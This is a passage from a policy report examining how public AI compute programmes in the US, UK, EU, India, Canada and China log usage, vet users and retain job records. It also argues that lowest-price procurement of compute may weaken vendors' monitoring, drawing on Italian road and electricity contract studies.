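This matters more because a project can use several machines. The NAIRR Pilot sets no upper limit on requests, whether for one resource or several together. It recommends choosing a single resource unless the work needs more than one site, for example to study how to spread training across several locations. Applicants may also hold more than one active project. The model answer with 200 training runs, which Michael and Middelkoop mark "excellent", divides its work between machines in San Diego and at Purdue University.

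For the federally funded machines, someone can add up usage across sites. *ACCESS Metrics* (Weeden, 2024) describes a team at the University at Buffalo that collects usage data for ACCESS, the NSF's programme for sharing advanced computers, and for the NAIRR pilot. The sites send the team their scheduler logs and performance readings from individual machines. The team combines these with the allocations database, which lists users, project leaders, organisations and awards. Anyone with both sets of records could see that one professor's two projects at two sites ran in the same month.

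ACCESS's *Introduction* to the system, called XDMoD, says that programme officers can also view data from all the service providers and run their own queries. Officials can compare different machines using a common unit, the ACCESS Credit Equivalent, which ACCESS defines as one hour on one processor core of a particular San Diego computer. The unit does not translate directly into FLOP, so an overseer would do better to get the chip type and hours from the logs.

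Weeden does not mention logs from commercial donors, so the account is probably incomplete there. The NAIRR Pilot has a working group that coordinates reports on resource usage, and donors may well report to it. But no published document describes anyone adding a project's hours on donated machines to its hours on federal ones. A developer who trained a model halfway on a company's chips and finished at a university centre would leave a complete record of the second half, but perhaps only the amount of compute awarded for the first.

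Donated access to finished models complicates the count further. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the partners, and one of Michael and Middelkoop's example requests is for 125 million tokens a month on an OpenAI model. A team could use such an allowance to generate synthetic training data and then train a new model on a federal machine. The European Commission would normally count the compute for both steps towards the new model's total, but NAIRR's records would list them as two unrelated allocations in different units.

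### Credits that the government buys

NAIRR also offers federally funded cloud time through the San Diego Supercomputer Center's CloudBank, which has been available through NAIRR in its current form since December 2025. CloudBank makes awards in dollars, which researchers can spend on Amazon, Google, IBM or Microsoft machines. According to ACCESS's *CloudBank Research*, it creates the cloud accounts, monitors usage continuously, deducts charges from the researcher's award and sends spending alerts. CloudBank's staff also pay the companies' monthly bills, according to HigherGov's *CloudBank 2*. The federal award that funds the service runs from August 2025 to July 2030 and stood at $37 million in June 2026.

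A public university has a single ledger for four commercial clouds. If a group split a training run between Amazon and Google, both sets of charges would come out of the same award. CloudBank keeps this ledger because it needs to know when each researcher's money runs out.

CloudBank has handled both purchased and donated credits. In 2024 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would manage the pilot's Amazon and Microsoft credits, while both companies were contributing to the programme. How much usage the university can see seems to depend mainly on whether the accounts run through its service, and much less on whether the credits were bought or donated.

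Spending records in dollars, like India's subsidy figures, do not show how much compute the money bought, but CloudBank's staff could probably work out the GPU-hours from the cloud companies' bills. Few CloudBank users are likely to interest a safety overseer, because ACCESS advises researchers against using it for large or GPU-intensive jobs, which they can run more cheaply on public machines.

### What donors give and what they can take back

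Nvidia's contribution was worth about $30 million, according to FedTech (2024). The first part was about 1,000 node-months on its DGX Cloud service. Each node has eight GPUs, so that comes to 5.8 million GPU-hours. The total in FLOP is much less certain. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would be 8.3 × 10^24 on H100s, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but only 2.6 × 10^24 on the older A100s.

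No single project received close to the whole amount. NVIDIA describes its offer as at least four nodes for at least a month, or about 23,000 GPU-hours. On H100s, that is roughly enough compute for someone modifying a small general-purpose model to take on a provider's duties under the European Commission's guidelines. Another donor, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised one million H100 hours, according to the NSF, which would be enough for a single developer to train a model using about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated the compute allocated through the whole initial pilot at about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding 750,000 hours that the programme had not tied to particular systems. A developer given all the compute in that estimate would have reached only a third of the systemic-risk threshold.

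The machines Nvidia donated were also unusually easy to monitor. Each group had its own, so nobody had to separate its work from other users'. The NSF then gave the San Diego centre a grant to support the groups, and Bruch (2024) lists performance monitoring among the centre's tasks. The centre wanted to help researchers get more out of the chips, but it needed much the same readings that an auditor would use to recognise training.

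Donors gain some influence in return. They sit on the matching committee, where they can read proposals unless the applicants have opted out, and individual resources can have their own eligibility rules. Under a newer scheme, Deep Partnerships, companies collaborate directly with selected projects, and deadlines, expectations and project length vary by partner. Microsoft offered Azure credits this way and has since closed its call. These arrangements could help oversight, since a company whose engineers work with a project for months will know far more about it than a reviewer who reads a three-page proposal, but the knowledge stays with the company unless the programme asks for it.

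Donors can also stop giving. Dahan and colleagues' slides from January 2026 list Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "On Pause", and Michael and Middelkoop's slides from September 2025 also listed all three that way. Neither presentation gives a reason, and there seems to be no public explanation. The donations may have run out. ALCF had warned on its page for an earlier call for proposals that some resources might leave the pilot as projects used up the available contributions, and Nvidia's offer, at four node-months or more for each project, would have covered 250 projects at most. The companies may instead have made a commercial decision, and an outsider could not tell the difference.

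Whatever the reason for the pause in donations, researchers have still had access to two of the three companies' clouds, Amazon's and Google's, through CloudBank since December 2025. Federal money pays for this access, within CloudBank's modest limits. This may be an improvement for overseers, because the charges now pass through a public ledger.

The federal officials who make up the NAIRR pilot's programme office recruit the partners and set the policies on their participation, so they could make usage reports a condition of taking part. But a company that dislikes the condition can stop donating compute, and the programme would lose that free capacity. A government that buys compute can at least threaten to buy from another company. A donor that leaves may also take its logs with it, and the pilot's public guidance does not appear to set a period for which it must keep them.

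### What the operations centre could change

The new operations centre will not own any of the machines. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids that led to the award, bars the centre from using the money to buy or run the hardware behind researchers' projects, or to hold the competitions that select and fund resources. It will therefore have to get its information from the providers.

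The centre's strongest power is its duty to set security requirements for users, partners and resources. The NSF does not specify these requirements, so the centre could require only multi-factor authentication, or it could make every provider check names against sanctions lists and report unusual use. Its leadership team needs experience in "research security", the American term for protecting research from theft and improper foreign influence, so the centre is more likely to ask about undisclosed foreign backers than about dangerous models.

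The call for bids is more specific about measuring success. It suggests counting active users and providers, the students and researchers served, and the parts of the country reached. Later measures might include patents, start-ups, jobs and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR. These measures would help the NSF defend the programme's budget, but they would be almost useless to a safety overseer. The list is open-ended, though it does not include the compute used by a project or a training run.

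The centre must submit an updated plan for its metrics six months after the award, around March 2027. By about September 2027 it must replace the pilot's website with a new portal and explain how it will take over allocations and user support. If the NSF wants a running total for each project and each organisation, it would be easiest to ask before the centre builds the portal, because by the end of the handover providers will have got used to whatever format the centre chose. The total would need an identifier that every provider, including the donors, attaches to its usage records.

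All of this helps audits less. NAIRR requires users to make their research products openly available, which gives outside evaluators something to examine, while developers on India's panel can keep their models private. But the NAIRR rule may produce only a published paper. If a group releases its model's weights, anyone can test them, but the release can't be undone. A group that used its allocation for something forbidden would also be unlikely to publish the result.

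### Vouchers and invoices

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, to which the federal government committed up to C$300 million, lets companies choose their own compute provider. A small or medium-sized company buys cloud compute and claims back up to two-thirds of the cost if the service is Canadian, or half if it is foreign. When the fund opened in mid-2025, companies could request between C$100,000 and C$5 million. A company would have to spend C$7.5 million on Canadian services to get the full C$5 million, and that spending would buy 10^25 FLOP only if each H100 hour cost no more than about C$1.08.

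The Canadian government treats this kind of payment as a contribution. Unlike a grant, a contribution requires the recipient to account for the money and allows the government to audit it. The fund therefore has a right to audit spending, which NAIRR's public guidance does not mention. An audit would check whether the company bought the compute, but the accounts would not show whether it trained the model it described.

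Chinese cities' compute vouchers are also mostly partial refunds. Shenzhen announced in December 2024 that it would issue up to 500 million yuan of "training vouchers" a year, paying up to half of a company's contract for rented AI compute, or 60 per cent for start-ups, normally capped at 10 million yuan. Rules vary between cities, but claimants generally need a signed contract, invoices and proof of payment, and some cities also want evidence of use. Without that evidence, a company and a friendly provider could sign a contract for hours that nobody uses and share the subsidy. Evidence of use also brings the city closer to the figure that compute accounting needs.

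Paying part of a company's compute invoices seems to give a government better records than accepting donated compute from a provider. The government receives a bill, and a company that pays a third or a half of it has a reason not to order chips it will leave idle. A free allocation provides neither the bill nor that incentive, and the only public figure may be the size of the award. But invoices cover only the compute that a company claims for, and a company with several subsidiaries might claim through each of them unless officials check for common owners.

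Both methods also give a government less information than NAIRR already gets from its federal sites, which send in logs of individual jobs. This comparison is based on the kinds of document each scheme produces, since nobody seems to have checked a programme's totals against what its users ran. A government could easily improve its records of donated compute by asking each donor for a monthly bill that lists the chip type, the hours and the project's identifier, with a price of zero.

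## What does a government see on a cluster it owns?

The federal sites that send NAIRR their job logs are public computing centres, which kept such logs long before AI became a concern. Each centre shares one large machine among many projects. Before it starts a job, it has to know who submitted it, which project it belongs to and how much of that project's award is left, and an overseer would want much the same facts.

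### From login to job record

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge, according to the government's programme page, *AI Research Resource*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, decides who gets time on Isambard-AI, and Bristol sets the terms of access, according to slides for a cybersecurity workshop from STFC (2024), a UKRI council.

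Members of a successful group log in through their own universities. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* gives each person a separate user ID for every project, to be used only for that project's work, so hours are counted toward the right project.

To run a large program, users of such a centre normally submit a short script to the scheduler, giving the number of nodes (the separate computers that make up the cluster), the time needed and the program to run. Many centres use an open-source scheduler called Slurm, which logs every job against its project and can deduct the hours from the project's balance. Staff can cancel any job with one command. Slurm can also keep a copy of each script if the centre turns that option on, which would help an auditor because the script usually names the program and often the dataset.

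Each node sends readings such as processor load and memory use to a monitoring system so that staff can find faults. The centre also knows the type of chip because it bought them, so it has every input to the hardware formula for training compute without asking the user. The scheduler counts hours when the chips are idle, so only the node readings show how hard the chips worked.

India's National Supercomputing Mission (NSM), which runs separately from the IndiaAI panel, collects usage data centrally. C-DAC, the government computing centre, manages many of the NSM's machines. Under C-DAC's *Standard Operating Procedures for NSM HPC Systems* (2021), every NSM system runs C-Chakshu, a program that reports usage in real time. IndiaAI has to get the same kind of data from 15 vendors.

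C-DAC also sends monthly "virtual" bills to outside researchers who pay nothing. They start with a six-month credit of Rs 100,000, which buys about 2,400 GPU-hours at the listed price of 70 paisa a GPU-minute. Even on H100s, which are faster than anything the mission had in 2021, that would provide less than 4 per cent of the EU's lowest compute threshold. A government could ask compute donors for similar zero-price invoices, and C-DAC's bills show that this is practical.

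C-DAC's scheduler limits these users to eight nodes for four days, 16 for two days or 32 for one, so a long training run appears in the log as a series of jobs, each resuming from the last checkpoint. An overseer who looked only for one very large job would miss the run, but could find it by adding up the project's jobs, which all carry the same project name.

Adding up awards would not capture all use of a cluster. New York's Empire AI, a cluster shared by a consortium of the state's universities, lets users whose allocation has run out keep working for three months in free, low-priority queues, according to Harrison's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources*. The scheduler should log those hours too, but they would not appear in any list of awards.

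Each site also keeps its own records. EuroHPC, the EU body that buys shared supercomputers, leaves each machine to a host with its own scheduler. Under its call for AI projects (EuroHPC JU, 2024), one award could cover several machines under a single project ID, which would let someone add up a developer's hours across countries. Awards that member states make from their own share of machine time probably have different IDs.

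Centres differ in how long they keep job records. The operator of Discoverer, a EuroHPC machine in Sofia, may delete records of individual jobs six months after a project ends (Kolev 2026, *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)*). The University of Bristol's *Data Privacy Policy* says that Bristol keeps accounting records until two years after the service closes, and other system logs for at most five years. If a developer released a worrying model a year after training it, an investigator could probably reconstruct the training run in Bristol but might find only totals in Sofia.

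### Who vouches for the users?

Public centres mostly rely on project leaders to vet users. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires the leader of a project on the US network to vet everyone added to it, confirm that each ID belongs to the right person, and make sure that no user is under a federal research-security ban. Project leaders are also responsible for vetting identities on LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland (LUMI, 2026). The checks are therefore done by the person whose project an overseer might later want to examine. University logins are a partial safeguard, because a university knows whom it employs and teaches.

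Several centres check foreign connections more carefully than a grant programme usually would:

- ACCESS bars collaborators who appear on any of several US government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign organisations, and will not accept an American researcher who merely fronts for a foreign one.
- Empire AI's users must live in the US unless its director makes an exception, and nobody may log in from a list of restricted countries.
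- Isambard-AI's users vouch for their answers in any due diligence assessment, and may send and receive data only from locations that the university or UKRI has approved, under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*.
- The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US Department of Energy laboratory, refuses companies that Iran, North Korea or a few other countries own or control, under NLR's *Appropriate Use Policy*.

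The last of these rules comes closest to a beneficial-ownership check. None of them would stop an American or British group with bad intentions, and the US export rules have the same gap.

C-DAC checks outside researchers who want free time on an NSM machine more closely than those who pay. Applicants for free time submit a proposal, a CV and a statement of expertise, and a committee decides. Paying applicants need provide only "basic" information and proof of funds. This makes sense for protecting a budget, but a well-funded developer is more likely to train something an overseer cares about. ACCESS's system, in which reviewers examine larger requests more closely, suits an overseer much better.

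### Do centres look at what jobs do?

Unlike an ordinary cloud company, a public centre has a written description of its users' work that it can compare with the jobs they run. Isambard-AI's users may run only the project they described. On Discoverer, users need written approval before making any material change.

If the group that won time for a climate model and trained a malware model instead had been using Isambard-AI, it would have broken its contract. Bristol could suspend the group's access and, in some circumstances, halt its programs. To check compliance, it could also demand information about the group's "Material", which covers the software and data that users bring and the results they derive, and so presumably the weights of a trained model. Bristol may share details of that material with UKRI. These powers come close to a right to audit a training run, and Bristol also holds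 the logs.

However, somebody would first have to suspect the group. Kolev limits monitoring on Discoverer to what operations, security and accounting require. Staff do not routinely inspect users' datasets, but they can if the law, a contract or a substantiated security concern requires it. Centres monitor waste more actively. LUMI takes back part of an allocation if a project has used too little of it by the halfway point, and Discoverer treats serious, unexplained under-use as misuse. A group that used its full allocation to train a different model from the one it described would not trigger either under-use rule. Neither centre's published rules provide for running telemetry classifiers to check jobs against a project's description.

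In April 2026, the British government answered a written question about what monitoring or audit applied to AIRR to stop users training models in breach of copyright. The minister, Lloyd (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that users sign binding access agreements, and that the host may investigate, suspend access or withdraw compute if there is evidence or reasonable suspicion of a breach. She did not mention any routine check.

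Discoverer has the right to audit commercial customers for billing and for compliance with its security and civilian-use rules, which is the closest any of these centres comes to a routine audit. The published rules for Isambard-AI, LUMI, Discoverer and Empire AI don't mention any scheduled or past audits of training runs, though a centre might have done one without publishing it.

The table compares when staff may look at users' data and who is responsible for the ethics of the work.

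| Machine or centre | When staff may look at users' data | Who answers for ethics or AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (UK) | They may ask users for information to verify compliance | The user's institution |
| LUMI (Finland) | To keep the service available, reliable and secure | The user |
| Discoverer (Bulgaria) | If the law, a contract or a substantiated security concern requires it | The user, with ethics review at the home institution |
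| Empire AI (New York) | Not specified | The user, under the member university's policies |
| National Laboratory of the Rockies (US) | At any time, without notice | Not specified |

### Privacy and open research

The American laboratory's rule shows that a public centre can inspect freely if it chooses. Its users have no expectation of privacy, and staff may open any file and pass what they find to the Department of Energy or the police. European centres work under stricter privacy law. CEA, the French atomic energy agency, declared its systems for analysing individual users' activity to the national privacy regulator, and forbids the staff who run them from disclosing what they learn. An employee who found an alarming training run would need a clear legal way to report it.

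American rules also restrict who sees the records. ACCESS may disclose logged information to cooperating organisations only for administration, operations, accounting, monitoring and security. It keeps proposals confidential to the applicants, reviewers, its own staff, the sites and the NSF, unless the project leader agrees to release them. A safety institute that wanted to compare a proposal with a job log would therefore need the leader's permission or a legal power. The stated reasons for these limits are privacy and confidentiality. Academic freedom probably matters too, though more through the habits of staff who see themselves as serving researchers than through written rules.

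Open-research norms also help overseers. Empire AI publishes each project's leader, title, abstract and reports. LUMI may publish a user's name, organisation, project description and resource usage. Under LRZ's *Usage Policies*, the Bavarian public centre publishes project descriptions unless a user asks for an exemption. Anyone with an account on Discoverer can see how much compute each project has used. This information doesn't show what a model can do, but an outsider could use it to identify the largest training projects without any legal power, which is rarely possible with customers of a commercial cloud.

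### Who reviews safety or ethics?

Reviewers of applications for public compute mostly judge scientific merit. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) has a stated focus on "ethical" AI, but reviewers score applications on excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan.

A single award can provide more compute than the level at which the EU ordinarily starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Under the 2024 call, a project on the Spanish machine MareNostrum 5 received a fixed 32,000 node-hours. Each node has four H100s, so that is 128,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The host checked that the project was technically feasible, and two independent experts scored it. Applicants promised not to use the results for military purposes, but none of the three scoring criteria covered the harm a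 model might do.

Reviews have since become faster. EuroHPC now also serves companies through its AI Factories, support centres built around its supercomputers. According to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, a company can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours within four working days. On H100s that is about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, more than twice the compute a company would need to modify someone else's small general-purpose model enough to become legally responsible for it. Four days is little time for reviewers to ask what the model is for. Under the general commitments in EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, users agree to acknowledge the compute, help with publicity events and submit a report at the end.

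Isambard-AI has the closest connection to a safety body. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* reproduces parts of the grant that paid for the machine. Its access principles list AI safety research among the machine's purposes and name the government's Frontier Model Taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, as a user. The institute therefore gets time on the machine, but the published extracts don't give it access to other users' logs. Under the privacy policy, accounting data goes to the bodies that allocate and fund the compute. The institute is part of the ministry behind the funding, so it could perhaps get usage totals by asking, though that is a guess about how Whitehall works.

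The grant's ethics clause covers building and running the machine, and the grant expressly excludes users' own research from its definition of the project. UKRI may inspect records to check how Bristol spent the money. Responsibility for a model therefore falls on the user's institution, which must also comply with the EU's AI Act where the Act applies.

Bristol requires advance review for one kind of dangerous content, terrorist material. A researcher who needs to store it must first get written permission from a research ethics committee, and the centre's director should then be notified. Any research on cryptocurrency mining needs the director's approval. Bristol could extend the rule on terrorist material to anyone who plans to train a model on malware or on data about dangerous pathogens, using its existing ethics committees.

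Bans on weapons work are more common. NSM forbids any use connected with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the American laboratory forbids the design of weapons of mass destruction. In practice, both bans depend mostly on the user's promise to comply. China goes further in linking compute with the regulation of models. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists registration requirements for large language models among the conditions attached to China's public compute.

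### Staff and security

Discoverer's operational manager oversees daily running and security, while a business development manager oversees new users and allocations. The support desk guarantees help eight hours a day, five days a week. Automatic monitoring continues outside those hours, but a job that starts on Friday evening could run for more than 60 hours before the desk reopens. Recognising that a job's behaviour does not match its description takes some knowledge of AI, and judging whether the resulting model is dangerous takes much more. A centre that hires people to keep a machine busy and help scientists with their code may not have either level of expertise.

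Public centres also have a mixed record on security. In May 2020 several in Europe, including the one that ran Britain's ARCHER supercomputer, shut out their users after intruders broke in with stolen login keys. At some sites the intruders were mining cryptocurrency. An intruder with a stolen key can look just like the researcher who owns it, so a log tied to named people can name the wrong person.

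Discoverer now accepts only keys that its staff have registered. It also requires users of its processor cluster to connect through a private network, but not users of its GPU cluster, where most AI work would run. The National Laboratory of the Rockies protects its research machines to the lowest of three federal security levels and does not encrypt stored data. Empire AI accepts only non-confidential data. These arrangements suit open science but would poorly protect the weights of a dangerous model. LUMI's AI Factory aims for stronger security, with controls that follow the international security standard ISO 27001, according to LUMI AIF (2026).

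### Machines that the state does not run

A government can own a cluster without operating it. Private or university contractors run most of the US Department of Energy's laboratories, including Oak Ridge. Laboratory staff keep the logs and follow the department's rules, so the government loses little visibility. It loses more when a technology company runs the machine. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, runs its forecasts on a supercomputer that Microsoft operates. The Met Office knows which jobs it submitted, but Microsoft would normally hold the records of the machines.

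Newer American projects also divide a machine's users between government and companies. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge. AMD would provide equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing time. The department announced another partnership with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle at Argonne. Presumably the laboratory would log its own researchers' jobs, and the companies would log whatever they or their customers ran. To total a machine's use, an overseer would then need both sets of records, and the department's right to the companies' records would depend on its contract.

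Europe plans to do this on a much larger scale. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) invites industry-led groups to build and operate up to seven AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running models. The EU and member states will buy computing time at these sites and expect more than €20 billion from private investors.

Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) describes the January law that allows this. The law excludes "high-risk vendors" from the supply chain and lets the EU pass its share of computing time on to start-ups. During the negotiations, Council of the EU (2025) valued the EU's guaranteed purchases at up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment. Member states will also buy time, but private customers may still use most of each site.

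EuroHPC owns or co-owns the supercomputers it has already deployed, and public centres or publicly backed consortia generally run them. In the gigafactories it will be a large customer, much as the Indian government is for the providers on its panel, and the operators will hold the logs. The July announcement covers capacity, ownership and money but does not mention usage records. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects the sites to open within 18 months, so it may still have time to write reporting duties into the contracts.

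California's planned public cluster, CalCompute, has no logs yet because nobody has built it. SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, created a consortium to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027. Under the law, the University of California is the preferred home for CalCompute. If the university ran the cluster itself, it would hold the logs, as Bristol does. If it bought capacity from a cloud company, the company would hold most of them.

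### When the operator is also the overseer

Keeping the logs in public hands can create a conflict of interest. The European Commission sits on EuroHPC's governing board with 37 participating countries and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). The Commission also enforces the AI Act. If a start-up trained an unlawful model on free EuroHPC time, the Commission would have to investigate a company that its own programme had chosen to help, and a large fine would embarrass the programme. In Britain, a single ministry is responsible for both AIRR and the AI Security Institute. Both governments therefore have an incentive to be lenient with users, though nothing suggests that either has been.

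Regulators in other fields have faced the same difficulty. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body, largely because critics thought the commission was too close to the industry. A compute programme probably needs a smaller change. The agency that allocates compute could keep the logs, as long as an office with no stake in the programme could read them.

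That office would matter most when the government is the user. If a ministry trains a model on a vendor's machines, the vendor keeps its own copy of the records, which the ministry cannot quietly alter. On a state cluster, the user, the operator and the auditor may all answer to the same minister, who could classify the logs or let them expire. Giving an independent body a live view of job records would be technically simple, since Discoverer already gives every user one.

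## Does buying compute at the lowest price weaken oversight?

When a government buys compute from outside vendors, officials can easily rank bids by price per GPU-hour, but not by how carefully each bidder would keep logs or check customers. A vendor that plans to spend nothing on either can offer a lower price. Nobody appears to have compared compute vendors' monitoring with their bids, so the evidence has to come from other government purchases, mainly roads, electrical work, office goods and city services.

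### How the careless bidder wins

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published what became the standard theory of jobs with several tasks. If an employer can measure only some of the tasks, stronger rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores should expect them to put less effort into whatever the tests leave out. Similarly, a compute vendor earns money for each GPU-hour, which is easy to measure, but usually earns nothing for keeping good logs.

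Neglecting precautions also helps a vendor win an auction. Decarolis (2013) notes in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* that when a contract does not list every precaution the contractor should take, the bidder that spends least on precautions offers the biggest discount and is also the most likely to perform badly.

Suppose two vendors, A and B, each have costs of Rs 112 per GPU-hour before any monitoring, and monitoring costs another Rs 3. Both bid at cost. A always monitors, while B does so only if skipping it would cost more. (The figures are invented, although Rs 115 is also the average L1 price on India's panel.)

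| Contract terms on monitoring | A's bid | B's bid | Winner | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 112 | B | No monitoring |
| Monitoring required, but nobody checks | 115 | 112 | B | No monitoring, though officials think they have bought it |
| Monitoring required and tested | 115 | 115 | A tie | Monitoring, for Rs 3 more |

A requirement to keep logs may be worse than none if nobody checks compliance, because officials will rely on logs that do not exist and may learn they are missing only when an investigator asks for them.

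Tests can work without being certain to catch B. Skipping the monitoring saves B Rs 3 an hour but exposes it to a penalty, so B will monitor if

p × F > 3

where p is the chance that a test catches B and F is the penalty in rupees per GPU-hour. If tests catch one careless vendor in ten, the penalty has to exceed Rs 30 an hour, about a quarter of the price. If they catch one in two, anything above Rs 6 is enough.

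Monitoring would cost little compared with the chips. At Rs 3 per GPU-hour, monitoring all 438 million GPU-hours that India may buy in its latest round would cost about Rs 1.3 billion, or 3 per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's compute budget. The true figure is probably lower for logs, which vendors mostly collect anyway, and higher for staff who look into customers' owners. But users have no reason to want monitoring, because even a start-up on the full 40 per cent subsidy would pay Rs 1.80 of the Rs 3 and get nothing useful in return. The government therefore has to ask for it.

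### What happened in Italy

Turin offers a fairly clean test of what happens when a public buyer switches to the lowest price. Italian authorities used to award most road contracts by automatically excluding the highest discounts and choosing a bid near the average. In 2003, after collusion among bidders became public, the city of Turin began awarding every contract to the lowest acceptable bid, and the surrounding county followed two months later. The central government then challenged the change in court, which stopped other authorities from copying it. Decarolis could therefore compare Turin with similar authorities in northern Italy that had kept the old rule, using simple road contracts worth €300,000 to €5 million.

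| Change after the switch | City of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as a share of the maximum price | Up 12 to 14 points | Up about 8 points |
| Cost overruns, as a share of the maximum price | Up 4 to 7 points | About a third as large, not statistically significant |
| Delay, as a share of the agreed time | Up 19 to 39 points | About a third as large, not statistically significant |
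| Days between opening the bids and awarding the contract | Up 24 to 34 | Up 35 to 59 |

The city saved about €180,000 per auction at first, then lost between a third and a half of that to overruns. The county saved less but kept more of it. The days shown in the last row probably explain part of the difference, since authorities use them to have engineers question bidders whose prices look suspiciously low. Decarolis gives other reasons the county might have managed contractors more strictly, including a tighter budget. The comparison also covers only two authorities. The study measures cost and time but not the quality of the finished road, which is the closer equivalent of a vendor's monitoring.

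The best evidence on quality comes from Acea, the company that supplies Rome's electricity. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) studied its grid maintenance contracts in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*. In October 2007 Acea's engineers began scoring randomly chosen work sites against 136 requirements on safety and quality. Contractors met only about 25 per cent of the requirements they were scored on. All the contracts included penalties, but Acea never enforced them because the courts were too slow. This case is an example of the second row of the vendor table.

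In December 2007 Acea told its contractors that the scores would count for 25 per cent of the marks in future auctions, with price counting for the rest. Compliance passed 80 per cent before the first such auction and later settled at about 90 per cent. Contractors improved most on the requirements with the most marks, but they were not just learning to please the inspectors, because blackouts also became rarer and shorter than at comparable companies. Acea paid virtually nothing extra, as the contractors bore the cost. They strongly opposed the scheme, and Acea's new managers dropped it after 36 auctions, amid doubts about whether EU law allows a buyer to score a bidder's past performance.

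Acea then went back to choosing contractors on price alone, but gave its inspectors the power to stop work until a contractor had fixed serious violations. Compliance stayed at around 90 per cent. This is good evidence that a buyer can choose on price and still get the quality it specified, as long as somebody checks the work and a bad result has consequences for the contractor. The researchers helped design the scheme and it covers one company, so a compute programme shouldn't count on gains of the same size.

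Lowest-price rules are popular partly because they leave officials little room for favouritism. *Active and passive waste in government spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) suggests that corruption may not be the main thing to worry about. It compared what Italian public bodies paid for equivalent standard goods, and used the introduction of a national agency's framework agreements to find out why some paid more. An official who overpays in return for a bribe has reason to avoid the agency's deals, while one who overpays through bad management should welcome them. The paper attributed 83 per cent of the waste to bad management, which it calls passive waste because the official gains nothing from it.

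If compute is similar, officials who leave monitoring out of a tender are more likely to have forgotten it than to have been bribed to omit it. A central panel would then help, because one competent team could write the terms for everyone. But *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* warns that strict award rules without later checks may just move corruption to the stage where an official decides whether the contractor has done the job.

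### How far compute resembles roads and office goods

Buying GPU-hours is more like buying office goods than building a road. One H100-hour is much like another, prices are easy to compare, and users notice at once if the machine does not run. Overruns on Turin's scale seem unlikely, since compute purchases don't run into surprises such as unmapped pipes. The parallel with delays is closer, as India's vendors had installed only about half of the approved chips by mid-2025.

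Skimping on monitoring should be easier to hide than skimping on asphalt. A bad road cracks visibly, but missing logs cause no trouble until an investigator needs them, perhaps years later. The Turin results may therefore understate the problem.

Acea is the best comparison of the three. Only an inspector would notice violations of many of its requirements, such as those on workers' legal status. It also repeatedly bought similar jobs from the same firms, and Andreyanov and colleagues think a rating scheme works only for a buyer that does this. IndiaAI, which invites new bids every quarter, would qualify, but a ministry that signs one contract every five years would not.

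Going back to Turin's old rule of choosing the bid nearest the average would be a poor way to avoid careless bidders. Decarolis (2018), in *Comparing public procurement auctions*, estimates that this rule reduces efficiency by at least 11 to 41 per cent, because the cheapest capable firm often doesn't win. Asking the lowest bidder to justify its price looks better. In India's first round, the lowest bid for eight linked H100s was about an eighth of the quoted market price. Published accounts describe a technical review before officials opened the price bids, but no later check on whether a price was believable.

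### Panels and price matching

In an ordinary auction, vendor A would lose to B. On a panel like India's, A can still join by matching B's price of Rs 112, but it then loses Rs 3 per chip-hour unless it drops its monitoring too. That would be about Rs 26 million a year on 1,000 chips running continuously. One bid from a vendor that skips monitoring can therefore set the price for the whole panel, including vendors that had planned to monitor.

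Communications Today's *The IndiaAI GPU procurement makes progress* reports that all requests for a type of chip go to the lowest bidder until it has no capacity left, and only then to the other vendors in rotation. Most subsidised training may therefore run at the vendors with the strongest reason to have cut their costs. A vendor that only matched the lowest price might get little work while demand is weak, and would then be unlikely to invest in monitoring customers.

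Fixing prices for a long period causes another problem, which economists have studied in framework agreements. Under these agreements, as with a panel, the government picks suppliers in advance and its agencies order from them later. In Chile, such agreements covered more than 120,000 products by the end of 2011, and some of those products cost more than on the open market. Gur, Weintraub and Escobar set out to explain why in *A Procurement Auction Model for Framework Agreements*.

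Under a framework agreement, the supplier has to hold its price, while the buyer is free to go elsewhere. The buyer leaves when costs fall and the open market becomes cheaper, and stays when costs rise and the supplier's old price is below the market's. The supplier therefore makes most of its sales when they are least profitable, and bids higher to allow for that. The later version of the model, in *Framework Agreements in Procurement*, predicts higher average prices than if the government held a new auction each time it needed something. The paper recommends tracking what the winner charges other customers, linking the price to an index of suppliers' costs, and letting suppliers cut their prices to compete with the market.

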